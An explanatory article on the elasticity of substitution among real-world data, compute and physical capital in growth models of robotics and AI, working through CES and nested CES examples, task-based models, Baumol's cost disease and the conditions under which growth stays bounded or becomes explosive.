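# Elasticity of substitution among data, compute and physical capital in models of robot-driven growth

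## What does the elasticity of substitution measure?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. It matters a lot in forecasts of growth driven by AI and robots, because the inputs to that growth may not expand together. Suppose computing power becomes a hundred times more plentiful, while the number of robots and the stock of recordings from which robots learn stay the same. In the simplest formula in common use, the economy could then produce anywhere from the same amount as before to about fifty times as much, depending only on the elasticity.

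The computing half of that thought experiment has a precedent. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but that nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

### Production functions and the three inputs

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) make the usual assumptions that more of any input raises output, that each further unit adds no more than the one before, and that doubling every input doubles output (constant returns to scale).

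The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. In a competitive market, firms pay each input its marginal product, because a rival would outbid any firm that paid less. An input's share of total spending on inputs, called its cost share, therefore equals its marginal product times its quantity, divided by output. Under constant returns, the shares add up to one.

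Most of the literature works with two inputs, capital and labour. Growth through robots calls for a different list:

- Real-world data means records of physical interaction, such as robot trajectories and sensor readings, that someone must collect outside a computer. A log of ten thousand attempts to grasp a cup counts. The output of a simulator does not.
- Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems.
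- Physical capital means robots, machines, buildings, and energy and transport equipment. Computing hardware falls outside it, so the chips in a data centre belong to compute, while the building and the power plant that feeds it belong to physical capital.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask whether an improved computer is like a larger number of old computers or like a longer working day for its user, which they note is a long-standing puzzle in the growth literature. Measuring compute in calculations rather than machines corresponds to the first option, since a chip that runs twice as fast counts as twice as much compute.

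### The definition and the CES formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent and output stays constant. If compute becomes one per cent cheaper relative to robots, a warehouse might run more compute-intensive route-planning software so that slightly fewer robots can move the same parcels. If its ratio of compute to robots rises by half a per cent, σ is 0.5.

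Conversely, if the relative supply of an input rises by one per cent, its relative price must fall by 1/σ per cent before buyers will take the extra amount. When σ = 0.5, the relative price must fall by two per cent.

John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the measure independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Nothing in the definition forces σ to stay the same as the mix of inputs changes. In 1961 Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow published a production function in which it does, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, which Growiec and Muck describe as probably the most popular framework in which factor shares can change. For two inputs and constant returns it reads:

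Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, C is compute, and R combines robots and the data they learn from, which models with three inputs treat separately. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. If we choose units so that today's C and R both equal 1, then today's output is also 1 and a is compute's present cost share. The substitution parameter ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

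Notation varies. The HET Website gives the exponent the opposite sign, so a negative exponent there means easy substitution. Trammell and Korinek replace the weights with a productivity term that multiplies each input, which changes the units but not the behaviour.

The formula has three limiting cases. As σ falls to 0, it approaches Y = min(C, R), and the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. The standard example is bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, where extra wheels without frames add nothing to output. At σ = 1, the formula is undefined because ρ is 0 and the exponent 1/ρ requires dividing by zero. Its limit there is the Cobb-Douglas function Y = C^a · R^(1 − a), in which a 1% rise in compute always raises output by a%, where a is the exponent on compute. As σ grows without bound, ρ approaches 1 and output becomes a weighted sum, aC + (1 − a)R. The inputs are then perfect substitutes,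 and a firm buys only the one that gives more output for the money.

### A hundredfold rise in one input

Suppose the weights are equal and C rises from 1 to 100 while R stays at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1/0.505, or 1.98. With σ = 1, output is the square root of 100, which is 10. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² = 30.25. The table includes other values of σ and shows the highest output that unlimited compute could reach. It also shows compute's cost share after the increase, which was 50 per cent at the start.

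| σ | ρ | Output when C = 100 | Output with unlimited C | Compute's cost share when C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19 | 1.19 | about 0% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 7.5 | 512 | 37% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | no limit | 91% |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 | no limit | 99% |

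At σ = 0.5, nearly all the gain in output comes from the early increases in compute. Doubling compute raises output by a third, and a tenfold increase raises it by 82 per cent. Increasing compute from 100 to 10,000 times its original level adds about one per cent to output.

Economists call inputs with σ below 1 gross complements and inputs with σ above 1 gross substitutes. Gross substitutes can still raise each other's marginal product. At σ = 2, for example, the hundredfold rise in compute raises a robot's marginal product 5.5 times. Only perfect substitutes leave each other's marginal product unchanged. So the fact that better AI makes a robot more valuable does not show whether σ is above or below 1.

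A value above 1 also implies that output is possible with none of one input because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, gross substitutes are not essential. With R = 0 and C = 100, the formula at σ = 2 still gives 25 units. That may be tolerable for software or legal advice, but compute cannot load a lorry without a machine or a person. A σ above 1 between compute and robots can therefore at best describe input mixes some way from R = 0.

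### Where the ceiling comes from

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a negative power of a very large number is close to zero. As compute grows without limit, the term a·C^ρ vanishes and leaves:

highest possible output = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × R

The ceiling on output is the scarce input's weight, raised to the power 1/ρ, times the quantity of that input. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, this gives 0.5^(−1) = 2, so no amount of computing will more than double output, although doubling R would double the ceiling. R is then the binding input, which Jones and others call a "weak link". Jones and Tonetti describe the extreme case, with many tasks instead of two inputs. If the elasticity is below 1 and the output of every task except one is infinite, total output equals the output of that one task.

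The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. When σ is 0.2, the ceiling is 19 per cent above today's output. When σ is 0.9, it is 512 times today's output, and a hundredfold rise in compute still leaves output far below it. A forecaster who knows only that the inputs are complements, meaning that σ is below 1, therefore knows that a limit exists but not whether output will ever get close enough for it to matter.

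In a talk on the same essay, Jones says that software makes up 2 per cent of GDP, so infinite software would make the United States only 2 per cent richer. With a scarce weight of 0.98, the ceiling formula gives the same gain at σ = 0.5, but half a per cent at σ = 0.2 and about 20 per cent at σ = 0.9. Weak links therefore do not in general imply his rule that the gain equals the task's share of GDP. His rule may rest on different reasoning, though, because the formula holds the scarce input at its old level. The people and machines that now produce software could move to other work, and that alone would add about 2 per cent.

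The other, larger illustration appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. It reports Jones's calculation that AI could replace all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and raise GDP by only 19 per cent. The post describes the numbers as illustrative. The ceiling formula gives the same figure with a weight of 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the elasticity that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical commentary, attributes to Jones. With σ = 0.5, the same scenario would double GDP. The modest result therefore depends at least as much on the assumed elasticity as on anything about AI.

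### Cost shares and Baumol's cost disease

Nobody observes σ directly, but spending leaves a trace of it. In the CES formula the ratio of the two marginal products, and so of the two prices, is a/(1 − a) × (C/R)^(−1/σ). Multiplying by the ratio of quantities gives the ratio of spending:

spending on compute ÷ spending on robots and data = a/(1 − a) × (C/R)^ρ

The sign of ρ determines whether compute's share of costs rises or falls as its relative quantity grows. In the hundredfold example at σ = 0.5, the relative price of compute falls 10,000-fold, which more than offsets the rise in quantity, and compute's share drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. At σ = 2, the price falls only tenfold and the share rises to 91 per cent. At σ = 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel and the share stays the same. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) calls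 it the standard proposition about the elasticity that the faster-growing of two factors gains income share when σ is above 1 and loses it when σ is below 1.

The best-known case of the losing side comes from Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which divides the economy into activities where output per hour of labour keeps rising and activities where it can hardly rise at all. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour each, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to use less labour. School teaching is similar, since parents judge it partly by class size. Workers can move between the two sectors, so wages rise together. Higher productivity offsets the higher wages in manufacturing and keeps unit costs steady, but concerts have no such offset, so their relative cost rises without limit. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease.

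Whether the slow sector also takes a growing share of spending depends on how buyers respond to the change in relative prices, which is measured by σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two outputs. If productivity in the fast sector grows at rate r, then after t years the relative price of the slow sector's output has risen by a factor e^(rt), and buyers have cut its relative quantity by a factor e^(σrt). Relative spending on it therefore changes by a factor e^((1 − σ)rt), which grows over time if σ is below 1 and shrinks if σ is above 1. The same algebra applies to consumer goods and to firms' inputs.

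If r is 2 per cent a year and the two sectors start with equal spending, after 50 years the slow sector's share of spending rises from 50 to 62 per cent at σ = 0.5, or falls to 27 per cent at σ = 2. Baumol worked through two cases without using σ. In the first, demand responds just enough to keep relative outlays constant, which is σ = 1. In the second, the ratio of outputs never changes, which is σ = 0, and nearly all labour ends up in the slow sector while growth fades towards zero.

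He also saw that some activities with slow productivity growth would shrink rather than take up a growing share of spending. His examples included handmade pottery and large stately houses, which had close enough substitutes that buyers could switch as prices rose. Trammell and Korinek use a similar contrast. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarcer. Factory goods and handmade goods are good substitutes, so the share of spending on factory goods grew as they became plentiful.

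If σ were below 1 in robotics, cheaper computing would raise the share of costs going to robots and data collection, which computing cannot replace, even if neither had improved. A rising share of this kind is one sign that an input is binding.

Cost shares need careful interpretation as evidence about σ, though. A chart in the talk by Jones puts computing's share of US value added between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent from 1985 to 2025, while the quantity of computing grew enormously. If the weight a in the formula is constant, a share that moves so little suggests a σ close to 1. But a rises each time firms find a new use for computers, so the same stable share could come from a much lower σ combined with four decades of new uses. Jones reads the chart as a sign of weak links, with falling prices outweighing the spread of computers to more uses.

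## How do growth models combine data, compute and physical capital?

The two-input formula of the previous section treated robots and the data they learn from as a single input. Once they are separate, a modeller has to decide which inputs to combine first. The simplest choice is to combine all three at once, by adding a third term to the CES function:

Y = [a·D^ρ + b·C^ρ + c·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

D is real-world data, C is compute, and R now stands for robots and other physical capital alone. The weights a, b and c add up to one, and ρ depends on σ as before.

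This function applies the same σ to every pair of inputs. A modeller may believe that extra training compute can partly make up for missing recordings, but that no amount of compute can lift a box. The function cannot represent both beliefs. If compute and robots rise 100-fold while data stays fixed, output with equal weights rises to 2.9 times today's level at σ = 0.5 and 49 times at σ = 2, but no value of σ in between describes the two relations separately.

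*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls its formula nested but applies a single elasticity of substitution to all three inputs, which are traditional capital, labour and AI capital. AI capital covers GPU clusters, data-centre infrastructure and proprietary model weights. The paper supports the formula with estimates of 0.5 to 0.8 for information technology and labour, but the formula applies the same elasticity to AI capital and traditional capital, a pair those estimates do not cover.

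### Two ways to nest three inputs

A nested CES function relaxes the restriction by combining two inputs with one elasticity, the inner σ, and then combining the result with the remaining input using another, the outer σ. The two nestings below use equal weights, an inner σ of 2 (ρ = 0.5) and an outer σ of 0.5 (ρ = −1).

In nesting A, data and compute make capability, and capability then combines with robots:

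capability = (0.5·D^0.5 + 0.5·C^0.5)²
Y = 1/(0.5/capability + 0.5/R)

In nesting B, compute and robots make machinery, and machinery then combines with data:

machinery = (0.5·C^0.5 + 0.5·R^0.5)²
Y = 1/(0.5/machinery + 0.5/D)

If compute and robots rise 100-fold while data stays fixed, A and B produce very different outputs from the same inputs and elasticities. In A, capability rises to (0.5 + 5)² = 30.25, and output to 1/(0.5/30.25 + 0.5/100), or 46.4. In B, machinery rises to 100, but data is still 1, so output rises only to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98.

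| Inputs raised 100-fold | Output in nesting A | Output in nesting B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Robots | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| Data | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Compute and robots | 46.4 | 1.98 |
| Compute and data | 1.98 | 46.4 |
| Robots and data | 46.4 | 46.4 |

Equal weights inside each nest give robots half of all initial costs in A and data half in B. If each input starts with a third instead, the 100-fold rise in compute and robots gives 39 in A and 2.9 in B, so the gap does not come from the weights.

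Nesting A assumes that computing can extract more skill from the same recordings, perhaps through larger models or practice in simulation, and that using that skill requires a body. Nesting B assumes that computing and machinery can partly replace each other. For example, fast control software might let a factory use cheaper, less precise arms. But in B neither one can replace experience of the physical world. The difference matters most in the fourth row of the table, because chip factories and robot factories could both expand much faster than data collection.

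In the first row, only compute grows, and A and B predict the same output. We therefore cannot determine which nesting is right from a period in which compute grew much faster than the other inputs.

The published models closest to these nestings divide production into hardware and software. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the idea that output requires physical action and the information that directs it. Hardware provides the action and includes physical labour, physical capital and compute. Software provides the information and includes human cognitive work and AI. Hardware and software are complements, and *The Hardware-Software Model* treats the components within each as substitutes.

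Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write a version of this as a two-level CES function. Like nesting B, their function groups compute and robots together as physical capital, but it combines them with cognitive input from people and AI instead of data. They conclude that once AI can do every valuable task better than people, compute and robots will be the slowest-growing essential input and their share of income will rise towards one. In nesting B with fixed data, compute and robots are abundant and 99 per cent of costs go to data after the 100-fold increase. The results are opposite because cognitive input grows faster than compute and robots in the first model, while data do not grow in the second.

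### A worked case: AI capital, labour and machines

The outer elasticity can also reverse the sign of a result. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) studies how AI and longer lives affect saving, wages and births. Its model combines labour and AI capital in an inner nest with σ = 2, then combines that nest with physical capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes the outer σ at 1.

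More AI capital pushes wages up by raising output per worker and down by taking over part of the work. With physical capital at 33 per cent of costs, a 10 per cent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent, while labour's share of income falls by about 1 per cent. The higher wages raise fertility slightly.

Yango then replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function and derives a general condition. AI raises wages if

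inner σ < outer σ ÷ physical capital's share of costs

With an inner σ of 2 and a capital share of about one third, the outer σ must exceed about 0.67 for additional AI to raise wages. Below that, machines and buildings are so scarce relative to the combined supply of labour and AI that adding AI mostly lowers the price of that supply, and wages fall with it.

According to the abstract, only an implausibly high elasticity between labour and AI would reverse the wage result. This holds for the Cobb-Douglas version but is doubtful for the general version, because the estimates Yango cites for capital and labour are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, with one of about 1.3, and they apply at least as directly to the outer elasticity as to the inner one. If the outer σ were 0.5 and cost shares were unchanged, the same 10 per cent increase in AI capital would lower wages by about 0.3 per cent. With an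 inner σ of 1, the effect would be positive again, so the sign depends on both elasticities.

This model has no data input, and its 0.67 threshold concerns wages and births, not whether growth is bounded or explosive. The same condition applies to nesting A if data replaces labour and compute replaces AI capital. It then determines whether more compute raises or lowers the value of an additional recording. Robots account for half of costs in A and the outer σ is 0.5, so more compute would raise that value only if the inner σ were below 1. The inner σ is 2, so a 100-fold rise in compute alone cuts the marginal product of data by 98 per cent. In nesting B, the same rise multiplies it by 3.7.

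Economists can therefore use the value of recordings to distinguish the two nestings even where they can't do so from output. If compute grows much faster than the robot fleet, a fall in what robotics firms will pay for another hour of recordings favours A, and a rise favours B. The test would be rough, because better learning algorithms also change what a recording is worth.

### Where algorithmic progress enters

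Better algorithms enter a production function as a multiplier, and the modeller has to choose what it multiplies. A training method that reaches the same skill with half the calculations works like a doubling of compute. A method that lets a robot learn to fold a shirt from half as many demonstrations works like a doubling of data. Doubling a multiplier on the whole function makes every input twice as productive, including the robots' motors and grippers.

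Most models of AI growth focus on compute. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the hardware-software framework, digital software is the product of a technology level, algorithmic efficiency and the volume of compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, also multiplies compute by software efficiency. In GATE, a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design improves only chips that have yet to be built.

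At σ = 1 the choice matters little. In a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling the efficiency of compute multiplies output by 2^a, where a is the exponent on compute, regardless of how much compute there is. We could move that factor to the front of the function and call it general progress. Below σ = 1 this no longer works, because raising the efficiency of an abundant input adds less and less to output, just as adding more of the input would. The next table starts after the 100-fold rise in compute and robots, with data unchanged, and shows the further gain in output when algorithms become twice as good.

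| What the doubling multiplies | Gain in nesting A | Gain in nesting B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 57% | 0.3% |
| Data | 6% | 98% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

A forecast that multiplies the whole production function by a term for algorithmic progress assumes that better software can make up for a shortage of any input, whether data, compute or physical capital. That might be a fair approximation for programs that write other programs, but it is a strong assumption for delivery robots, because better software cannot double the number of parcels that fit in a van.

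### Tasks instead of inputs

Another group of models starts from tasks. Joseph Zeira began this literature in 1998, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later used it to study AI as a form of automation. Jones and Tonetti use a version with two layers. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of task i = (machine productivity in i × machines used) + (human productivity in i × people used)

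A firm assigns each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper per unit of output. A CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 then combines the outputs of the tasks, so more of one task cannot easily replace another. In farming, tilling has passed from hand labour to an ox and plough and then to a GPS-guided tractor, but the soil must still be tilled for the crop.

A small example shows why this differs from an ordinary CES function of machines and people. A warehouse has two equally weighted tasks, moving and packing, with σ = 0.5 between them. One unit of machines moves parcels and one unit of people packs them, and output is 1. If the machines become 100 times better at moving, output rises only to 1.98, because packing is the binding task. If the machines can also pack equally well, the firm divides them between the tasks so that each task's output reaches 50.5.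 Total output is then also 50.5, the same as perfect substitutes would have given, although the elasticity between tasks is still 0.5.

The model can be written as a CES function of total capital and total labour, each with its own productivity multiplier, but these multipliers change whenever a task passes from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between capital and labour is then no longer σ. In the task model, a faster computer raises machine productivity in the tasks that computers already perform, but not a person's productivity in a task done unaided. The two-input function does not specify these effects.

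The task model is a natural way to think about robots, which take over jobs one task at a time. Nested CES functions can also combine substitution with complementarity, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge, but they need a fixed grouping of inputs, whereas the task model allows a task to move from workers to machines. The task model does not specify how a machine's productivity in a task depends on data, compute and equipment. A robot that packs as well as a person needs all three, and assuming that it can perfectly replace the person does not determine whether these inputs can replace one another.

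### How published models treat data

Data most often enters growth models as D^η, with η between 0 and 1. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, write a firm's output as

Y = D^η × L

where L is labour, and they suggest that η lies between 0.03 and 0.10. At those values a 100-fold rise in data raises output by 15 to 58 per cent. *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021) uses the same function, and *The Nexus between Dataization and Technological Progress in General Equilibrium of Macroeconomics* (2025) makes technology equal to D^η in a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour.

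Models that multiply D^η by another input cannot show data becoming a binding input, whatever the value of η, because this form is Cobb-Douglas, so σ = 1. The small exponent means that each additional recording adds less than the one before, but fixed data does not cap output. If we replace L with the machinery of nesting B and raise compute and robots 100-fold while data stays fixed, output rises 100-fold. With σ = 0.5 between data and machinery, it rose 1.98-fold.

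Jones and Tonetti describe the form as helpful for tractability and do not present it as a finding. Their subject is who should own data, and their model has no capital. They want to capture the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same recordings at once. Doubling the workforce alone doubles output, so doubling workers and data together more than doubles it.

Nonrivalry also makes cost shares a weaker guide to an input's importance. If firms in this model paid workers their full marginal product, wages would use up all of output and leave nothing to pay for data. Low spending on data is therefore poor evidence, in a model of this type, that data contributes little.

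Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, object to putting data directly into productivity. In their model a firm produces k^α units of a good from capital k, and multiplies them by a quality A. Quality depends on how closely the firm's production technique matches the best one, which keeps shifting. Data helps the firm predict where the best technique will be, so that

quality = g(squared distance from the best technique)

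where g falls as the distance grows. A prediction error cannot fall below zero, and part of the shift is random and unpredictable anyway. With either limit, data alone cannot sustain growth, although it can if firms also use it in research. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) takes the research route, with data helping to create new varieties of goods.

For a robot, the prediction might be how a wet cardboard box will behave when gripped. The robot learns a lot from its first thousand attempts, and after a million it rarely drops a box. Returns to data diminish in the same way in the model, and with a fixed amount of capital, even unlimited data gives only finite output, as in a CES function with σ below 1. Unlike in that CES function, a firm with little data can still expand output without limit by adding capital, because each unit of capital continues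 to produce goods of poor quality. That assumption may suit a retailer with weak sales forecasts, but it is less suitable for a robot that has never learned the task.

### Is there a model with all three inputs?

The closest is Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, which adds data to the task model. Machine productivity in task i is

f_i × (effective data for task i)^η

where f_i describes how readily data for that task turns into skill. Data from other tasks counts towards the effective total at a discount, so records of stacking plates could help a robot stack bowls. The effective total is a weighted sum, which makes the different kinds of data perfect substitutes for each other at fixed rates. Data and capital have σ = 1 within a task, and any σ is possible between tasks. The paper goes on to study how production generates new data as a by-product.

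Farboodi and colleagues give compute no term of its own. They assume that cheaper compute and better algorithms affect all tasks equally, through the price of capital. They motivate this with measurements of how a language model's error falls as its size and training data grow. The error is roughly the sum of two terms, one for model size and one for training data, and they assume the model is so large that only the data term remains. This removes any possibility that a shortage of compute limits what a robot can learn. They also assume that productivity is the reciprocal of the error, which they call a substantial assumption.

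In a variant described in a footnote, which may fit robotics better, machine productivity is zero until effective data passes a threshold, and grows only from there. Extra capital therefore adds nothing until data passes the threshold, after which data and capital can again substitute for each other.

| Model | Data | Compute | Physical capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti (data) | D^η, σ = 1 with labour | absent | absent |
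| Farboodi and Veldkamp | improves quality, with a limit | absent | yes |
| Farboodi and colleagues | D^η within each task | only through the price of capital | yes |
| Yango | absent | part of AI capital | yes |
| Growiec and colleagues | absent | inside physical capital | yes |

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) includes the computing cost of running AI workers in its calculations but acknowledges that they omit the cost of robotic systems.

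No published growth model appears to treat real-world data, compute and physical capital as three separate inputs, or to estimate the elasticities among them jointly. Nestings A and B are therefore illustrations, and their elasticities of 2 and 0.5 are assumptions. A joint estimate would need firms or periods in which the three inputs grew at different rates, including some in which robots and compute both grew faster than data.

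## When does the elasticity decide between bounded and explosive growth?

The examples so far raised an input 100-fold without asking where the extra robots, chips or recordings came from. A growth model has to answer that question, because an economy can make some inputs out of its own output and has to wait for others. Output can then follow one of four paths:

- In a one-off rise, output climbs to a higher level and stays there. This happens when compute grows without limit while robots and data stay fixed and σ is below 1.
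- In growth capped by the slowest input, output keeps rising, but in the long run only as fast as the input that grows most slowly.
- In sustained exponential growth, output rises at a roughly constant percentage rate, because the economy keeps reinvesting in inputs whose returns do not fade away.
- In explosive growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* uses "explosive" differently, for any year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. Constant growth of 40 per cent a year would qualify, although it is exponential in the sense used here. A one-off rise can also qualify if it is fast enough. If output doubles once and then stops growing, it grows by 3.5 per cent a year when the doubling takes twenty years and 41 per cent a year when it takes two. The paper makes the same point about bottlenecks, which can limit how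 far output rises while still allowing very fast growth before it reaches that limit.

### One input that accumulates and one that does not

Suppose output depends on equipment, K, which the economy can build, and on a fixed input, F, such as land or a stock of recordings that nobody can add to.

Y = A·[a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·F^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is productivity and a is the weight on equipment. Each year the economy invests a fraction s of its output in new equipment, and a fraction δ of the old equipment wears out. Therefore

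growth rate of K = s·(Y/K) − δ

Growth continues only if output per unit of equipment, Y/K, stays high enough. Dividing the production function by K gives

Y/K = A·[a + (1 − a)·(F/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As equipment accumulates, F/K shrinks towards zero. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the term containing F disappears and Y/K falls to a floor:

lowest Y/K = A·a^(1/ρ) = A·a^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is above 1, Y/K stays above a positive floor, and equipment and output grow forever if s times this floor is greater than δ. When σ is below 1, Y/K has no such floor and falls towards zero as equipment accumulates. F sets a ceiling on output, and growth stops short of it, once all investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Growth also stops at σ = 1. Output then has no ceiling, but Y/K still falls as equipment accumulates, until replacement takes up all investment.

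The next table uses equal weights, a saving rate (s) of 30 per cent and wear (δ) of 5 per cent a year. At the start, equipment is worth two years' output, so A is 0.5 when K and F are both 1. Equipment first grows at 10 per cent a year and output at 5 per cent, whatever the elasticity. For growth to continue, the floor on output per unit of equipment must be higher than δ/s, which is 0.167.

| σ | Lowest possible Y/K | Long-run outcome |
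|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | output levels off at 1.7 times its starting level |
| 1 | 0 | output levels off at 3 times |
| 2 | 0.125 | output levels off at 14 times |
| 4 | 0.198 | output grows for ever, at about 1% a year |
| ∞ | 0.25 | output grows for ever, at 2.5% a year |

An elasticity above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for endless growth in this model. The dividing line here is σ = 2.7, but it would be σ = 2 with a saving rate of 40 per cent. Just above σ = 1, the floor is too low to matter much. At σ = 1.1, the exponent on a is 11 and the floor is one two-thousandth of A.

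These results are old. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked through three production functions in an economy where labour grows at a constant rate n and technology stands still. With fixed proportions, either labour or capital generally ends up partly idle. With a Cobb-Douglas function, output always ends up growing at the same rate as labour. His last example was

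Y = (a·√K + √L)²

which has an elasticity of 2. Y/K cannot fall below a² in this function, so output per head rises without end if s·a² exceeds n. De La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, points out that the elasticity was the hidden parameter in this sequence, rising from 0 to 1 to 2 as the outlook improved. He also gives a formula for the threshold, which in the notation above is

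threshold σ = 1/[1 + ln a/ln(s·A/δ)]

In 1960, John Pitchford solved the model for every value of σ in an article that Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004) reprint in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. In his version, the labour force also grows at a constant rate, which adds the second of the four paths. If σ is below 1 and the economy saves enough, output eventually grows as fast as labour, and a higher saving rate raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If σ is far enough above 1, a higher saving rate raises growth permanently.

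Pitchford also showed that when growth never ends, its long-run rate is the lowest the economy ever reaches. In the table, growth at σ = 4 starts at 5 per cent and slows towards 1 per cent. A high elasticity sustains growth, but nothing in this model makes growth speed up.

### Ten years of uneven growth

The same reasoning applies to compute, robots and data, except that all three now grow. Suppose they enter the three-input CES function with equal weights and a single σ. Suppose also that compute grows by 100 per cent a year, robots by 30 per cent and data by 10 per cent. After ten years the economy has 1,024 times as much compute, 13.8 times as many robots and 2.6 times as much data.

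| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after ten years (start = 1) | 6.5 | 33 | 155 |
| Growth in year one | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| Growth in year ten | 13% | 42% | 85% |
| Compute's share of costs after ten years | 0.2% | 33% | 86% |
| Robots' share | 16% | 33% | 10% |
| Data's share | 84% | 33% | 4% |

At any moment, output grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. All shares start at one third, so growth in the first year is almost the same at every elasticity. At σ = 0.5, spending then shifts towards data, and output growth falls towards data's 10 per cent. At σ = 2, spending shifts towards compute, and output growth rises towards 100 per cent.

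These three economies would be hard to tell apart by their output in the first year, although their outputs later differ by a factor of 24. The difference would show up earlier in the cost shares. At σ = 0.5, data already accounts for 42 per cent of costs after one year and compute for 23 per cent.

The elasticity also determines which investments are worthwhile. If compute stopped growing after year five, output in year ten would be 6 per cent lower at σ = 0.5 and 91 per cent lower at σ = 2. If data grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, output in year ten would nearly double at σ = 0.5 but rise by only 5 per cent at σ = 2.

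If each input grows at a fixed rate, no elasticity can make the growth rate of output rise without limit. Output growth is a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates, so it can't exceed that of compute, the fastest-growing input. Growth at σ = 2 therefore stays bounded, even though it speeds up throughout the ten years.

### Where explosive growth comes from

For growth to explode, productivity or the inputs have to grow faster and faster. Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest case, in which machines are perfect substitutes for people and output is eventually proportional to the stock of machines, Y = A·K. If productivity, A, is constant, growth is exponential. If A rises by 2 per cent a year for reasons outside the model, the return on each machine rises too, and an economy that grows at 10 per cent today grows at 20 per cent after 35 years. Output grows double-exponentially but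 stays finite at every date.

Growth becomes still faster if higher output raises A, for example because a richer economy does more research. Growth can then be hyperbolic, meaning that output reaches infinity at a finite date. In a real economy some other limit would intervene first, but the mathematics shows which economies accelerate until they meet such a limit.

Growth can be explosive at any elasticity of substitution, σ, if equipment and data grow in step. Suppose the two have equal weights in a CES production function, both start at 1, and neither wears out. Each receives new investment worth 10 per cent of output, and productivity rises by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in equipment. The two inputs then stay equal, and a CES function of two equal inputs gives the same output at every σ. Even at σ = 0, both inputs grow at 10 per cent a year at first, 20 per cent after 25 years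 and 50 per cent after 40 years, and they become infinite after 50 years.

The elasticity had no effect when output could buy both inputs, but it decides the outcome when output can buy only equipment. Suppose data stays at 1 while equipment still receives 10 per cent of output. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, output keeps rising because productivity does, but its growth rate falls towards zero. At σ = 2, the economy still explodes, after about 138 years instead of 50.

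The general condition follows from asking what happens when the economy adds 1 per cent to every input that it can make from its own output, its reproducible inputs. Output rises by their combined cost share, and it rises further because productivity improves by some amount, r per cent. If output rises by more than 1 per cent in total, the economy can afford a proportionally larger addition next time, and growth accelerates. So growth explodes if

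r + cost share of reproducible inputs > 1

If every input is reproducible, the cost share of reproducible inputs is 1, and any positive r is enough for explosive growth at any elasticity. Otherwise, the share changes as these inputs accumulate. When σ is above 1, the share rises towards 1, so growth eventually explodes for any positive r unless it stalls first, as it did at σ = 2 in the table on equipment. When σ is below 1, the share falls towards 0, and an explosion can last only if r is above 1, which means technology improves more than proportionally with investment. When σ is 1, the share stays constant.

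The condition assumes that better technology makes every input more productive, including the fixed one. If technology improves only equipment, data remains as scarce as before, and output at σ = 0.5 can at most double, however large r is.

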